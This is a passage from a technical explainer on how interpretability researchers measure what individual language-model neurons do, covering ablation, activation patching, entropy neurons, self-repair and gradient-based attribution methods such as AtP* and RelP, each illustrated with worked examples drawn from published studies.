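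Gibson computed the contribution of every token in the vocabulary to every first-layer neuron, with "the" as the current token. Gibson then kept only neurons whose 20th largest contribution, ignoring signs, was above 5, to exclude those that react strongly to only a few tokens. For most of the remaining neurons, the top tokens suggested a topic, such as astronomy, religion or programming.

The largest contributions to neuron 704 come from tokens such as "British", "favour", "centre" and "behaviour", and the most negative come from tokens such as "program", "mom", "favor" and "color". Gibson concludes that the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The neuron did not activate on the calibration text, so the method did not need an example in that text.

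On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' true contribution across the selected neurons. It was less accurate for texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of". For example, it systematically underestimated the heads' contribution to a neuron for religious text when the input was the Bible. These figures cover only the input from the six heads, but the neuron's activation also depends on the current token and the other heads. An accurate approximation therefore does not guarantee that the neuron activates only on the topic in question.

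The approach is also hard to extend. It covers only the first layer, and Gibson notes that it does not carry over easily to the Pythia models, whose position encoding can make a head's preference for one token over another depend on where the tokens are.

Gibson argues that the method is less vulnerable to the interpretability illusion because its results come from the model and not from a corpus. This is true of the token lists, which cover the whole vocabulary, but someone still has to interpret them, and the same list can suggest different meanings. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek R1 label the neurons from their top 50 tokens and leave out any that looked meaningless or offensive. DeepSeek R1 labelled neuron 704 "UK Culture and Governance", although its list includes "Sydney" and "Melbourne". "Commonwealth English" does not fit perfectly either, because the list also includes "Dublin"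 and the euro sign. A probe using articles about American politics in British spelling and articles about British politics in American spelling could help decide between the two labels.

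## What a neuron does to the prediction

Top examples and probes do not show how a neuron's activation changes the next-token prediction. Researchers can estimate this from the neuron's output weights without running the model, or they can change the activation during a run and compare the predictions. The two approaches can disagree because the output weights account for only one of the ways a neuron affects the logits.

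### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes using terms from causal inference. The total effect of changing a neuron's activation is the change in the output when everything later in the model can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other parts of the model keep their original values, so only the neuron's own addition to the residual stream differs. Indirect effects pass through later neurons and attention heads.

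Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 1 through its output weights, and also activates a later neuron that raises the difference by 2. If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the logit difference falls by 3, which is the total effect. If they also hold the later neuron at its original activation, the difference falls by only 1, which is the direct effect.

The direct effect on a token's logit has a simple formula:

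direct effect = (new activation − old activation) × (w_out · u) / s

Here u is the token's vocabulary vector and s is the number by which the final layer normalization divides the stream. Changing the neuron also changes s slightly, but the direct effect uses the original value of s. This makes little difference for most neurons.

The vocabulary vectors of all tokens form the unembedding matrix. Multiplying this matrix by w_out gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit per unit of activation, apart from the scale s. This takes a single matrix multiplication and requires no input text.

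A neuron directly affects only the prediction made at its own token position. After "The parents near the car", the model chooses between "are" and "is" at "car", so a neuron that fires on "parents" has no direct effect on the choice. It can affect the choice only if an attention head carries its output forward. In the last layer, a neuron's total and direct effects can differ only through s.

### Reading the output weights

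Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia models that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. They multiplied these neurons' output weights by the unembedding matrix, which showed that the neurons make most tokens that start with a capital letter more likely and most lowercase tokens less likely.

The neurons seem to promote whatever tends to follow a full stop, which is usually, but not always, a capitalized word. The lowercase tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress", which often follow a full stop in a web address. Among the capitalized tokens, "Finally" and "However" gained the most, while proper nouns, chemical elements and the run-together names that programmers use lost the most.

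Such a list is most reliable for neurons near the end of the model. A neuron in an early layer may mainly provide information to later layers, in which case its list is a poor guide to its function. The list also doesn't show how strongly the neuron activates or on which inputs. A neuron that could greatly raise the logit of "However" may rarely activate enough to do so.

### Replacing the activation

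To measure a neuron's total effect, researchers have to run the model with a different activation for that neuron, and the value they choose determines what the experiment measures. The last column of the table gives an example for a neuron in the last layer. Its activation is 2 on the original prompt, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit difference. The neuron's activation is 1.5 on average, 1.2 on a randomly chosen text, and 0 on a prompt that differs from the original by one word. For simplicity, the example keeps s fixed.

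| Method | New activation | Question | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What if the neuron added nothing? | −2 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a body of text | What if the neuron ignored the input? | −0.5 |
| Resampling ablation | Its value on a random other text | What if the neuron responded to an unrelated input? | −0.8 |
| Activation patching | Its value on a chosen, closely matched input | How much of the difference between the two predictions depends on this neuron? | −2 |

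Zero ablation makes this neuron look important, but most of what the ablation removes is a constant that the neuron adds on nearly every text. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its value on another text, so the result depends on which text the researcher draws, and one draw is not enough. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the results varied a good deal between prompts.

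All four methods can put the model in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. If a neuron's activation is 4 on half of all tokens and zero on the rest, its average is 2, a value it never takes. A resampled activation is realistic for the neuron, but it may not fit the activations around it. For example, a neuron for French may be inactive while every other neuron is responding to a French text. Later layers did not learn to process such combinations, so some of the damage to the prediction may come from this unfamiliar input.

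Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, distinguish the information lost through an ablation from this added noise. Their "neurons" are coordinates inside attention blocks, and their language models include OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. They ablated the same randomly selected neurons in different ways and compared the results. One method, "peak ablation", sets each neuron to its most common value. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct after they had ablated half of its neurons.

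| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak ablation | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean ablation | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero ablation | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampling, three kinds of random text | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Each method replaced the same units, so the differences in the results come from the replacement values. Resampling did by far the most damage, perhaps because it gives the model information about a different text. The other three methods gave similar results, especially in OPT, where the differences are within the variation between random selections. The choice of method should matter less for a single MLP neuron, particularly one that is rarely active, because the average and most common value of such a neuron are both close to zero.

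### Activation patching and the " an" neuron

In 2023, two researchers used activation patching to study how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the following word, which the model has not yet produced. GPT-2 Small so rarely ranked " an" above " a" that the researchers switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons each.

The experiment required two nearly identical prompts that led the model to predict different articles. Both began with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, which made the model more likely to continue with an article. The first prompt then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and the model gave " an" a probability of 64 per cent. The second prompt replaced "apple" with "lemon", and the model gave " a" the higher probability.

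The researchers ran the model on the lemon prompt but replaced one part's output with its output on the apple prompt. They measured how far this moved the logit difference (" an" minus " a") towards its value on the apple prompt:

recovery = (patched − lemon) / (apple − lemon)

If the difference is 2 on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt, a patch that raises it from −1 to 0.5 recovers 1.5 out of 3, or 50 per cent. A recovery of zero means the patch had no effect, and a negative value means it moved the prediction the wrong way.

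"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" first patches whole layers, and the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 31 stand out. Layer 0 is important to GPT-2 on almost any text, so the paper concentrates on layer 31 and patches its neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent of the logit difference, while patching the whole block recovered 49 per cent. The block's other 5,119 neurons therefore added nothing overall to the recovery, though some may have raised it and others lowered it. Testing all 184,320 neurons in the model this way would take a separate run for each one, so researchers often estimate such effects with gradients.

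The neuron's top examples on Neuroscope suggest that it matters beyond the single pair of fruit prompts used to find it, since it activated most on tokens directly before " an". The researchers then recorded its activation on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But the model made this prediction only about 1,500 times, while " an" occurred about 12,000 times, so the neuron is far from a complete detector of places where " an" belongs.

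The neuron's output weights are consistent with these results. Their dot product with the vocabulary vector for " an" is the largest of any neuron in the model, and their dot products with " An" and "an" are also high. This led the researchers to search for more neurons by output weights alone. One of the first they found, neuron 1921 in layer 28, matched " though", but its activation was a poor guide to whether the model would predict that word. The neuron also promoted " however", so it often activated before a word other than " though". Requiring a neuron and a token to be each other's best match gave cleaner results, and in the five strongest pairs the neuron's activation tracked the prediction.

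The researchers do not claim that a large dot product measures how much a neuron contributes to predicting a token. Several neurons with smaller dot products may together predict the same token, attention heads may predict it too, and later layers may cancel the neuron's contribution. They also did not fully answer their original question. Neuron 892 helps turn a decision into a prediction of " an", but the decision depends on earlier parts of the model. Patching suggested that the information about "apple" reaches the end of the prompt through attention in layer 26.

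The patched state is also artificial, because neuron 892 has its value from the apple prompt while the rest of the model runs on the lemon prompt. The experiment shows that restoring this neuron is enough to recover half of the difference. Testing whether the neuron is necessary requires the opposite patch, from the lemon prompt into the apple prompt.

### Neurons that change confidence

For the " an" neuron, patching and the output weights identify the same token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons whose output weights seem to have almost no effect. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when many tokens have similar probabilities and zero when one token has all the probability.

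Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, but they change all logits by almost the same amount, which by itself barely changes the probabilities. Training penalizes large weights and should shrink any that serve no purpose, so Stolfo and colleagues suspected that the neurons work through the final layer normalization.

For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0), and the vocabulary vectors for "is" and "are" are (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). Normalization divides the stream by its length, here 5, which gives logits of 6 and 8. If these are the only two tokens, the difference of 2 gives "are" a probability of 88 per cent. A neuron then adds (0, 0, 12) to the stream. Both vocabulary vectors are zero in the third coordinate, so the neuron's direct effect on both logits is zero. But the stream is now (3, 4, 12), which has a length of 13, so the logits shrink to about 2.3 and 3.1. "Are"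 is still more likely than "is", but its probability falls to 68 per cent.

GPT-2 Small has something very similar to this third coordinate. Its unembedding matrix turns a 768-dimensional stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The last dozen or so have almost no effect, and the six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively to these directions.

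To test the mechanism, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this twice for each neuron. In one version they recomputed the scale s after the ablation, which gives the total effect. In the other they kept s at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that depends on s is then

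1 − (direct effect) / (total effect)

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 when s can vary and by 0.002 when it cannot, 80 per cent of the effect depends on changes in s. For 100 randomly selected neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed substantially, and the share that depends on s reached about 80 per cent in GPT-2 Small and in two larger models, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. In Pythia and Gemma it was only 30 to 40 per cent, so much of the corresponding neurons' effect in those models does not depend on changes in s.

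Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small is one of the strongest. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the model's loss fell slightly where its prediction had been right but rose sharply where it had been confident and wrong. They describe the neuron as a hedge because it slightly increases the loss on easy tokens but prevents large losses on others.

The effect was largest on repeated text. The experiment used sequences of 100 tokens repeated once, and limited the neuron's activation in the second half to its average in the first. GPT-2 Small is normally confident in the second half because it can copy from the first. Limiting the neuron made the model even more confident, reducing entropy by up to 70 per cent. On naturally occurring repetitions of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20 per cent, so the artificial sequences exaggerate how much the neuron matters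 in ordinary text.

The researchers also traced part of the neuron's input to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. When they forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4.

The output weights of neuron 2378 don't clearly promote any tokens, so a researcher who read only those weights might dismiss it as unused. An ablation could also miss its effect if the researcher checked only whether the model's top prediction changed. Measuring loss or entropy avoids this, provided that the normalization scale isn't held fixed.

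### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found another group of neurons that affect confidence through the logits themselves. A token-frequency neuron changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If the change is −0.1 times the logarithm, a token that is 1,000 times as common as another loses 0.1 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.7 relative to it. Without any information about the context, the best prediction for each token is its overall frequency, and Pythia-410M's predictions move closer to these frequencies when the model is less certain.

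They identified the neurons with a variant of the same experiment. After ablating a neuron, they restored only the part of the logits that follows token frequency and checked how much of the neuron's effect disappeared. They used Pythia-410M because its training data are public, so its token frequencies are known.

Higher activations of neuron 417 in layer 23 move the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them corrects an excess. The output weights correctly show which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses, but the effect on the prediction depends on what the rest of the model has already added.

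### When ablation changes nothing

If ablating a neuron has no visible effect, the neuron may be irrelevant to the text the researcher tested, or other neurons may be enough to produce the same prediction without it. Suppose a model predicts "are" whenever the sum of two neurons' activations is above 1, and both activations are 2. Setting either neuron to zero leaves the sum at 2, so the prediction stays the same. The researcher has to ablate both, which brings the sum to 0, to see that the model uses them.

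Later parts of the model may also change their behaviour in response to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy models, both of which compute an output by adding a correction to a component. Suppose the component's value is 3:

| | Component | Correction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
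| Self-repair, component ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ablating the component leaves the output unchanged in both models. In the first, a later part was already cancelling the component's effect on the output. In the second, the component produced the whole output, and a later part took over only when the component was missing. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare what the later parts do before and after the ablation.

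McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of ablating whole layers by resampling in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also disrupts everything that depends on it. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the logit of the predicted token more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

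Earlier researchers suspected that such compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Ablating whole layers is imprecise, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in several models, including Pythia and GPT-2. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes its direct contribution of 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

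Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the rest of the model more than made up for the missing head, and the prediction improved. One head in Pythia-410M had a large direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating the head.

Part of the compensation comes from the same normalization that entropy neurons act through. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If s is the scale before the ablation and s′ the scale after it, and nothing else responds, then

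change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and s/s′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later part of the model has replaced it. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as rough.

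The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale fell in 91 per cent of cases with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed. But a fixed scale would hide most of what an entropy neuron does, so it is safer to measure the effect both with the scale fixed and with it free to change.

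Individual MLP neurons provide some of the remaining compensation. In ordinary runs, certain neurons in the last layer lower a logit that an earlier head has raised, and they lower it less when the head is missing. If the head adds 1 to the logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7, removing the head may lower the logit by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for a large share of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a larger model, the most compensating neuron offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined.

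These neurons varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16 per cent of tokens. McGrath and colleagues point out that MLP blocks of this kind respond to the model's internal computations and may have no clear meaning in terms of the input. The top examples for neurons in these blocks could therefore be hard to interpret even if each neuron has a consistent function.

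Cancellation is also common without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's addition pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector similar in direction to the one removed.

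In these models, the next layer may remove part of the effect expected from a neuron's output weights. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so its output weights are somewhat easier to trust. They did not test Pythia. Even in GPT-2 Small, though, Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that partly compensated for a missing attention head.

None of these experiments measured how the model compensates for the loss of a single MLP neuron, so the figures for heads and layers cannot be used to correct a neuron's ablation result. Rushing and Nanda suggest that researchers should still be able to find the most important parts of a model, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and self-repair is rarely complete. Researchers are more likely to miss parts of middling importance, which they may wrongly leave out because the model compensates for them unusually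 well.

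## Attribution: estimating the effect of every neuron at once

Exact patching takes a separate run for each of GPT-2 Large's 184,320 neurons. A neuron can also matter at one token position but not at another, so testing every neuron at every position of a 20-token prompt would take about 3.7 million runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of runs at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a much larger model.

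Attribution methods replace these runs with gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes these gradients by working back from the output through the layers. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at every position.

### Attribution patching

The simplest method, attribution patching, multiplies this gradient by the distance between the neuron's activation and a baseline:

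score = (h − h′) × (gradient of the output at h)

Here h is the neuron's activation on the prompt under study, and h′ is its baseline activation, which may be zero or its activation on a matched prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and the logit difference between "are" and "is" rises by 0.4 per unit of activation. The neuron's score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Some papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign, because they estimate the effect of replacing the original activation with the baseline. With a matched prompt, scoring every neuron takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

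The score is exact if the output changes linearly between h′ and h. For a neuron in the last layer, this is true of the logits as long as the final normalization scale stays fixed. Neurons in earlier layers also affect the output through later nonlinear functions, so their scores can be wrong. Suppose a neuron affects the output only through a later ReLU neuron, so that the output is max(0, h − 1). If h is 3 and the baseline is 0, the true change is 2. The gradient is 1 at h and 0 at the baseline, so the score is either 3 or 0, depending on where the gradient is taken.

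### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the actual activation, instead of using the gradient at one end. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. The score is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is the exact effect.

In practice, a program can measure the gradient at only a limited number of points. If it takes ten equal steps and measures at the end of each, the points are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. Seven of the ten are above 1, so the score is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The error is small, but each step requires its own backward pass, so the calculation takes about ten times as much computation as attribution patching.

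The researcher has to decide whether to move a model's neurons along the path together or one at a time. Suppose the output is the sum of two neurons' activations, capped at 2. Both activations are 2, and the baseline is zero.

| Method | Score of neuron 1 | Score of neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact ablation, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
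| Integrated gradients, both together | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When one neuron moves alone, the other keeps the output at its maximum, so the gradient is zero along the whole path. When both move together, the output rises during the first half of the path and then stays flat, and each neuron gets half the credit.

The second and third rows agree because, when a single neuron moves alone, the average gradient times the distance always equals the output at the end of the path minus the output at the start. An ordinary ablation measures the same difference in one run, so moving neurons one at a time saves no computation. Moving them together does save a lot, because each backward pass computes the gradients for every neuron on the path. However, the scores are then shares of a joint change and no longer predict the effect of removing one neuron.

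The method was designed for a network's inputs. Arora and colleagues compare three of the ways researchers have adapted it to internal units. "Conductance" moves the model's inputs from baseline to actual values and multiplies the gradient at each step by how much the neuron's activation changed in that step. "IG-inputs" uses the same path but averages the gradients first, then multiplies by the neuron's total change. "IG-activations" moves the internal activations directly, as in the examples above.

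Conductance and IG-inputs can disagree if a neuron's activation changes unevenly. Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 3 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0.5 in the second. Conductance multiplies each step's gradient by that step's change in activation, which gives 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The IG-inputs result is higher because the average includes the gradient from the first step, when the activation did not change. A paper that reports "integrated gradients" for neurons should therefore state which version it used.

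### Neurons that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues tested plain attribution patching on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They used it as a filter, ranking all the neurons by score and then patching the top ones exactly. Overestimating a neuron's effect does little harm, since the exact patch will reveal the error. Underestimates are worse because nobody will check the neurons they exclude. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates.

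The gradient estimate can fail when attention is saturated. An attention head's weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token has almost all the weight. Suppose a head compares two tokens and the first scores 8 higher than the second, giving it a weight of 0.9997. If a patch changes the difference from 8 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient at the original value predicts a fall of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix applies only to attribution scores for the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its weights. If a neuron acts through a saturated head in a later layer, its attribution score still depends on the nearly flat gradient.

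The other cause, cancellation, does affect neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 indirectly, through a later layer. Its true total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 4 per cent, the estimated total is 5 − 4.992 = 0.008, which is 25 times too small. An error of this size in either effect would not matter if the two effects did not nearly cancel.

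To find such neurons, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's addition to the residual stream. They add up the absolute values of the resulting scores and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a model has five layers, the neuron is in layer 1, and its indirect effect passes only through layer 3. Blocking layer 1 gives 0, blocking layer 3 gives 5, and blocking any other layer gives 0.008. The new score is (5 + 3 × 0.008) / 4 ≈ 1.26. This is far above the true effect of 0.2, but it is large enough for the neuron to get an exact test. The two corrections together are called AtP*.

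Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranking improved most on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, two had direct effects that were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as one would expect if a large indirect effect nearly cancelled the direct one. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between different indirect routes.

The correction is less useful when a researcher averages over many prompts, because a neuron's effects rarely cancel in the same way on all of them. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching for neurons on a larger set, such as their 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". Plain attribution patching worked only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts.

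Patching random subsets of the low-scoring neurons tests whether the scores missed an important one. If subsets that contain a certain neuron change the output by 1.3 on average and those without it by 1.1, the neuron's own effect is probably about 0.2. Repeating this gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the scores could have missed. The estimate assumes that effects roughly add up, which is not true of neurons that can replace one another.

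These tests concern how attribution ranks the neurons. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the scores are to the true effects, so their results support using attribution to choose which neurons to test, but not reporting the scores as measured effects.

### RelP: a simpler model for the backward pass

Another way to improve the estimate is to change the gradient itself. RelP, short for relevance patching, runs the model normally but treats parts of it as constants during the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time. The main rules are:

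- **Normalization:** the number that divides the residual stream stays fixed.
- **Activation functions:** GELU multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and this factor stays fixed.
- **Attention:** each head's attention weights stay fixed.
- **Products:** in gated neurons, each of the two multiplied terms gets half of the usual gradient.

The score is still the distance from the baseline times the (modified) gradient, and it still takes only one backward pass.

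When GELU's input is −0.75, its output is −0.17 but its slope is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient gives almost no credit for the output to anything that contributed to the input. RelP instead uses the fixed factor, about 0.227, as the slope. Multiplying this factor by −0.75 gives −0.17, so the contributions to the input together receive credit for the whole output.

Fixing the normalization scale has a less obvious drawback. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), with one neuron supplying the 3 and another the 4. The model divides the stream by its length, 5, then multiplies the first coordinate of the result by ten, giving a logit of 6.

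| | Neuron that supplies the 3 | Neuron that supplies the 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching with a zero baseline, estimated by ordinary gradients | 3.84 | −3.84 | 0 |
| RelP | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Exact effect of each neuron | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Ordinary gradients always add up to zero here, because making the whole stream longer or shorter doesn't change the normalized result. RelP gives the first neuron the right score but misses the effect of the second, which lowers the logit by making the stream longer. Entropy neurons work the same way, so RelP should give most of those in GPT-2 Small scores near zero, even though ablating them changes the model's confidence. Similarly, treating attention weights as fixed hides the effect of a neuron that changes where a later head attends.

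Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The model should continue with "Anna", and the matched prompt swaps the roles of the two people. For the outputs of MLP blocks, the correlations with the results of exact patching were:

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
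| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |

For attention outputs, the two methods were usually much closer, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching did slightly better (0.979 against 0.962).

The correlations in the table are for the outputs of entire MLP blocks at each position, so they need not contradict Kramár and colleagues, who found plain attribution patching very useful for neurons. Replacing a whole block's output is a larger change than replacing a single neuron's, and a straight-line estimate is more likely to fail over a larger change. GPT-2's first MLP block is a particular problem because almost everything later in the model depends on it. The correlations show that RelP is much better for blocks, but they don't measure how much it improves the estimates for single neurons.

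Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also did not use every rule in these runs. They let the attention weights vary in all models, and the rule for products did not apply to GPT-2 and Pythia because those models have no gates. Arora and colleagues fixed the attention weights in Llama 3.1 8B and scored individual neurons to find small groups responsible for verb agreement.

### What a conserved total means

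Researchers often justify rules like these by conservation, also called completeness, which requires the scores of everything that enters a layer to add up to the output. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP has this property in Llama when the baseline is zero. Their proof depends on the rule for products. If the two terms of a gated neuron are 3 and 4, their product is 12. The gradient for the first term is 4, so its score is 3 × 4 = 12, and the second term's score is 4 × 3 = 12. These scores add up to 24, twice the product. The rule halves the gradients, so each term scores 6 and the total is 12. Without this rule, the total would double each time a path passed through a gated MLP block.

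But removing either term reduces the product to zero, a change of 12, while each term's score is only 6. Conservation ensures that the scores add up to the output, but not that each score equals the effect of removing that neuron. A method that gave all the credit to one arbitrarily chosen neuron would also conserve the total.

The total also includes more than the contributions of one layer's neurons. Some of it comes from the part of the residual stream that passes around the MLP block, and some comes from learned constants in models that have them, such as GPT-2. Adding up neurons from different layers would count some contributions twice, because if a neuron in layer 2 acts only by activating a neuron in layer 5, both receive credit for the same change.

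RelP's accuracy may not come from conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained their high correlations while letting the attention weights vary, which can break conservation.

### Knowledge neurons

One of the best-known uses of attribution is the search for neurons that store facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They read its 36,864 MLP neurons, defined as they are here, at the position of the hidden word.

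For each fact, they filled in several templates from PARAREL, a dataset curated by experts, leaving the answer blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They then scored every neuron by integrated gradients, with the probability of the correct answer as the output, a baseline of zero and 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Finally, they kept only the neurons that passed this cutoff on most of the prompts for a fact. They first required 70 per cent of the prompts, then adjusted that threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five neurons. They reasoned that neurons for grammar or particular words would differ between prompts, while neurons for the fact would not.

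They applied this to 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with about nine prompts per fact. For comparison, they also selected neurons the same way but scored each one by its activation.

| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
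| Change in the correct answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

An average change of 29 per cent from about four neurons is large, and the neurons chosen by activation had almost no effect. But the first result partly follows from how the neurons were chosen. The score estimates how much moving a neuron from zero to its actual activation raises the answer's probability, so setting high-scoring neurons to zero should lower that probability. Doubling the activations is a better test because the score uses only activations between zero and the actual value.

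The paper's formula moves one neuron at a time, which would make the score equal the effect of zeroing the neuron. But moving each neuron separately would require about 6.6 million gradient calculations for a fact with nine prompts (36,864 neurons × 20 steps × 9 prompts). Finding the neurons for such a fact took only 13.3 seconds on average, so the program probably moved many neurons together.

Dai and colleagues also used the neurons to update facts and erase relations by changing the model's weights directly. They call these studies preliminary and the results promising, and report that the edits had a moderate influence on other knowledge.

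These results don't settle whether the neurons store facts. Niu and colleagues (2024) replied that such neurons respond to surface patterns in text, and the evidence from BERT fits that reading. Two facts with the same relation share more than one of their roughly four neurons, as they would if some neurons responded to a phrase such as "the capital of" rather than to a particular country. For the fact about Dublin, the two sentences with the highest activations both contained "the capital and largest city", while the two with the lowest mentioned Dublin and Ireland without calling Dublin a capital. Either a neuron that stores the fact or one that responds to the phrase would produce this result.

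A larger comparison has a similar problem. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the first part. Dai and colleagues hid the answer in the first group but random words in the second, so a neuron that responds to a missing place name could distinguish the two groups without storing any fact. A better comparison would use texts in which the missing word is also a place name but the relation is different, such as "The largest port in Ireland is".

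### Which heads activate a neuron

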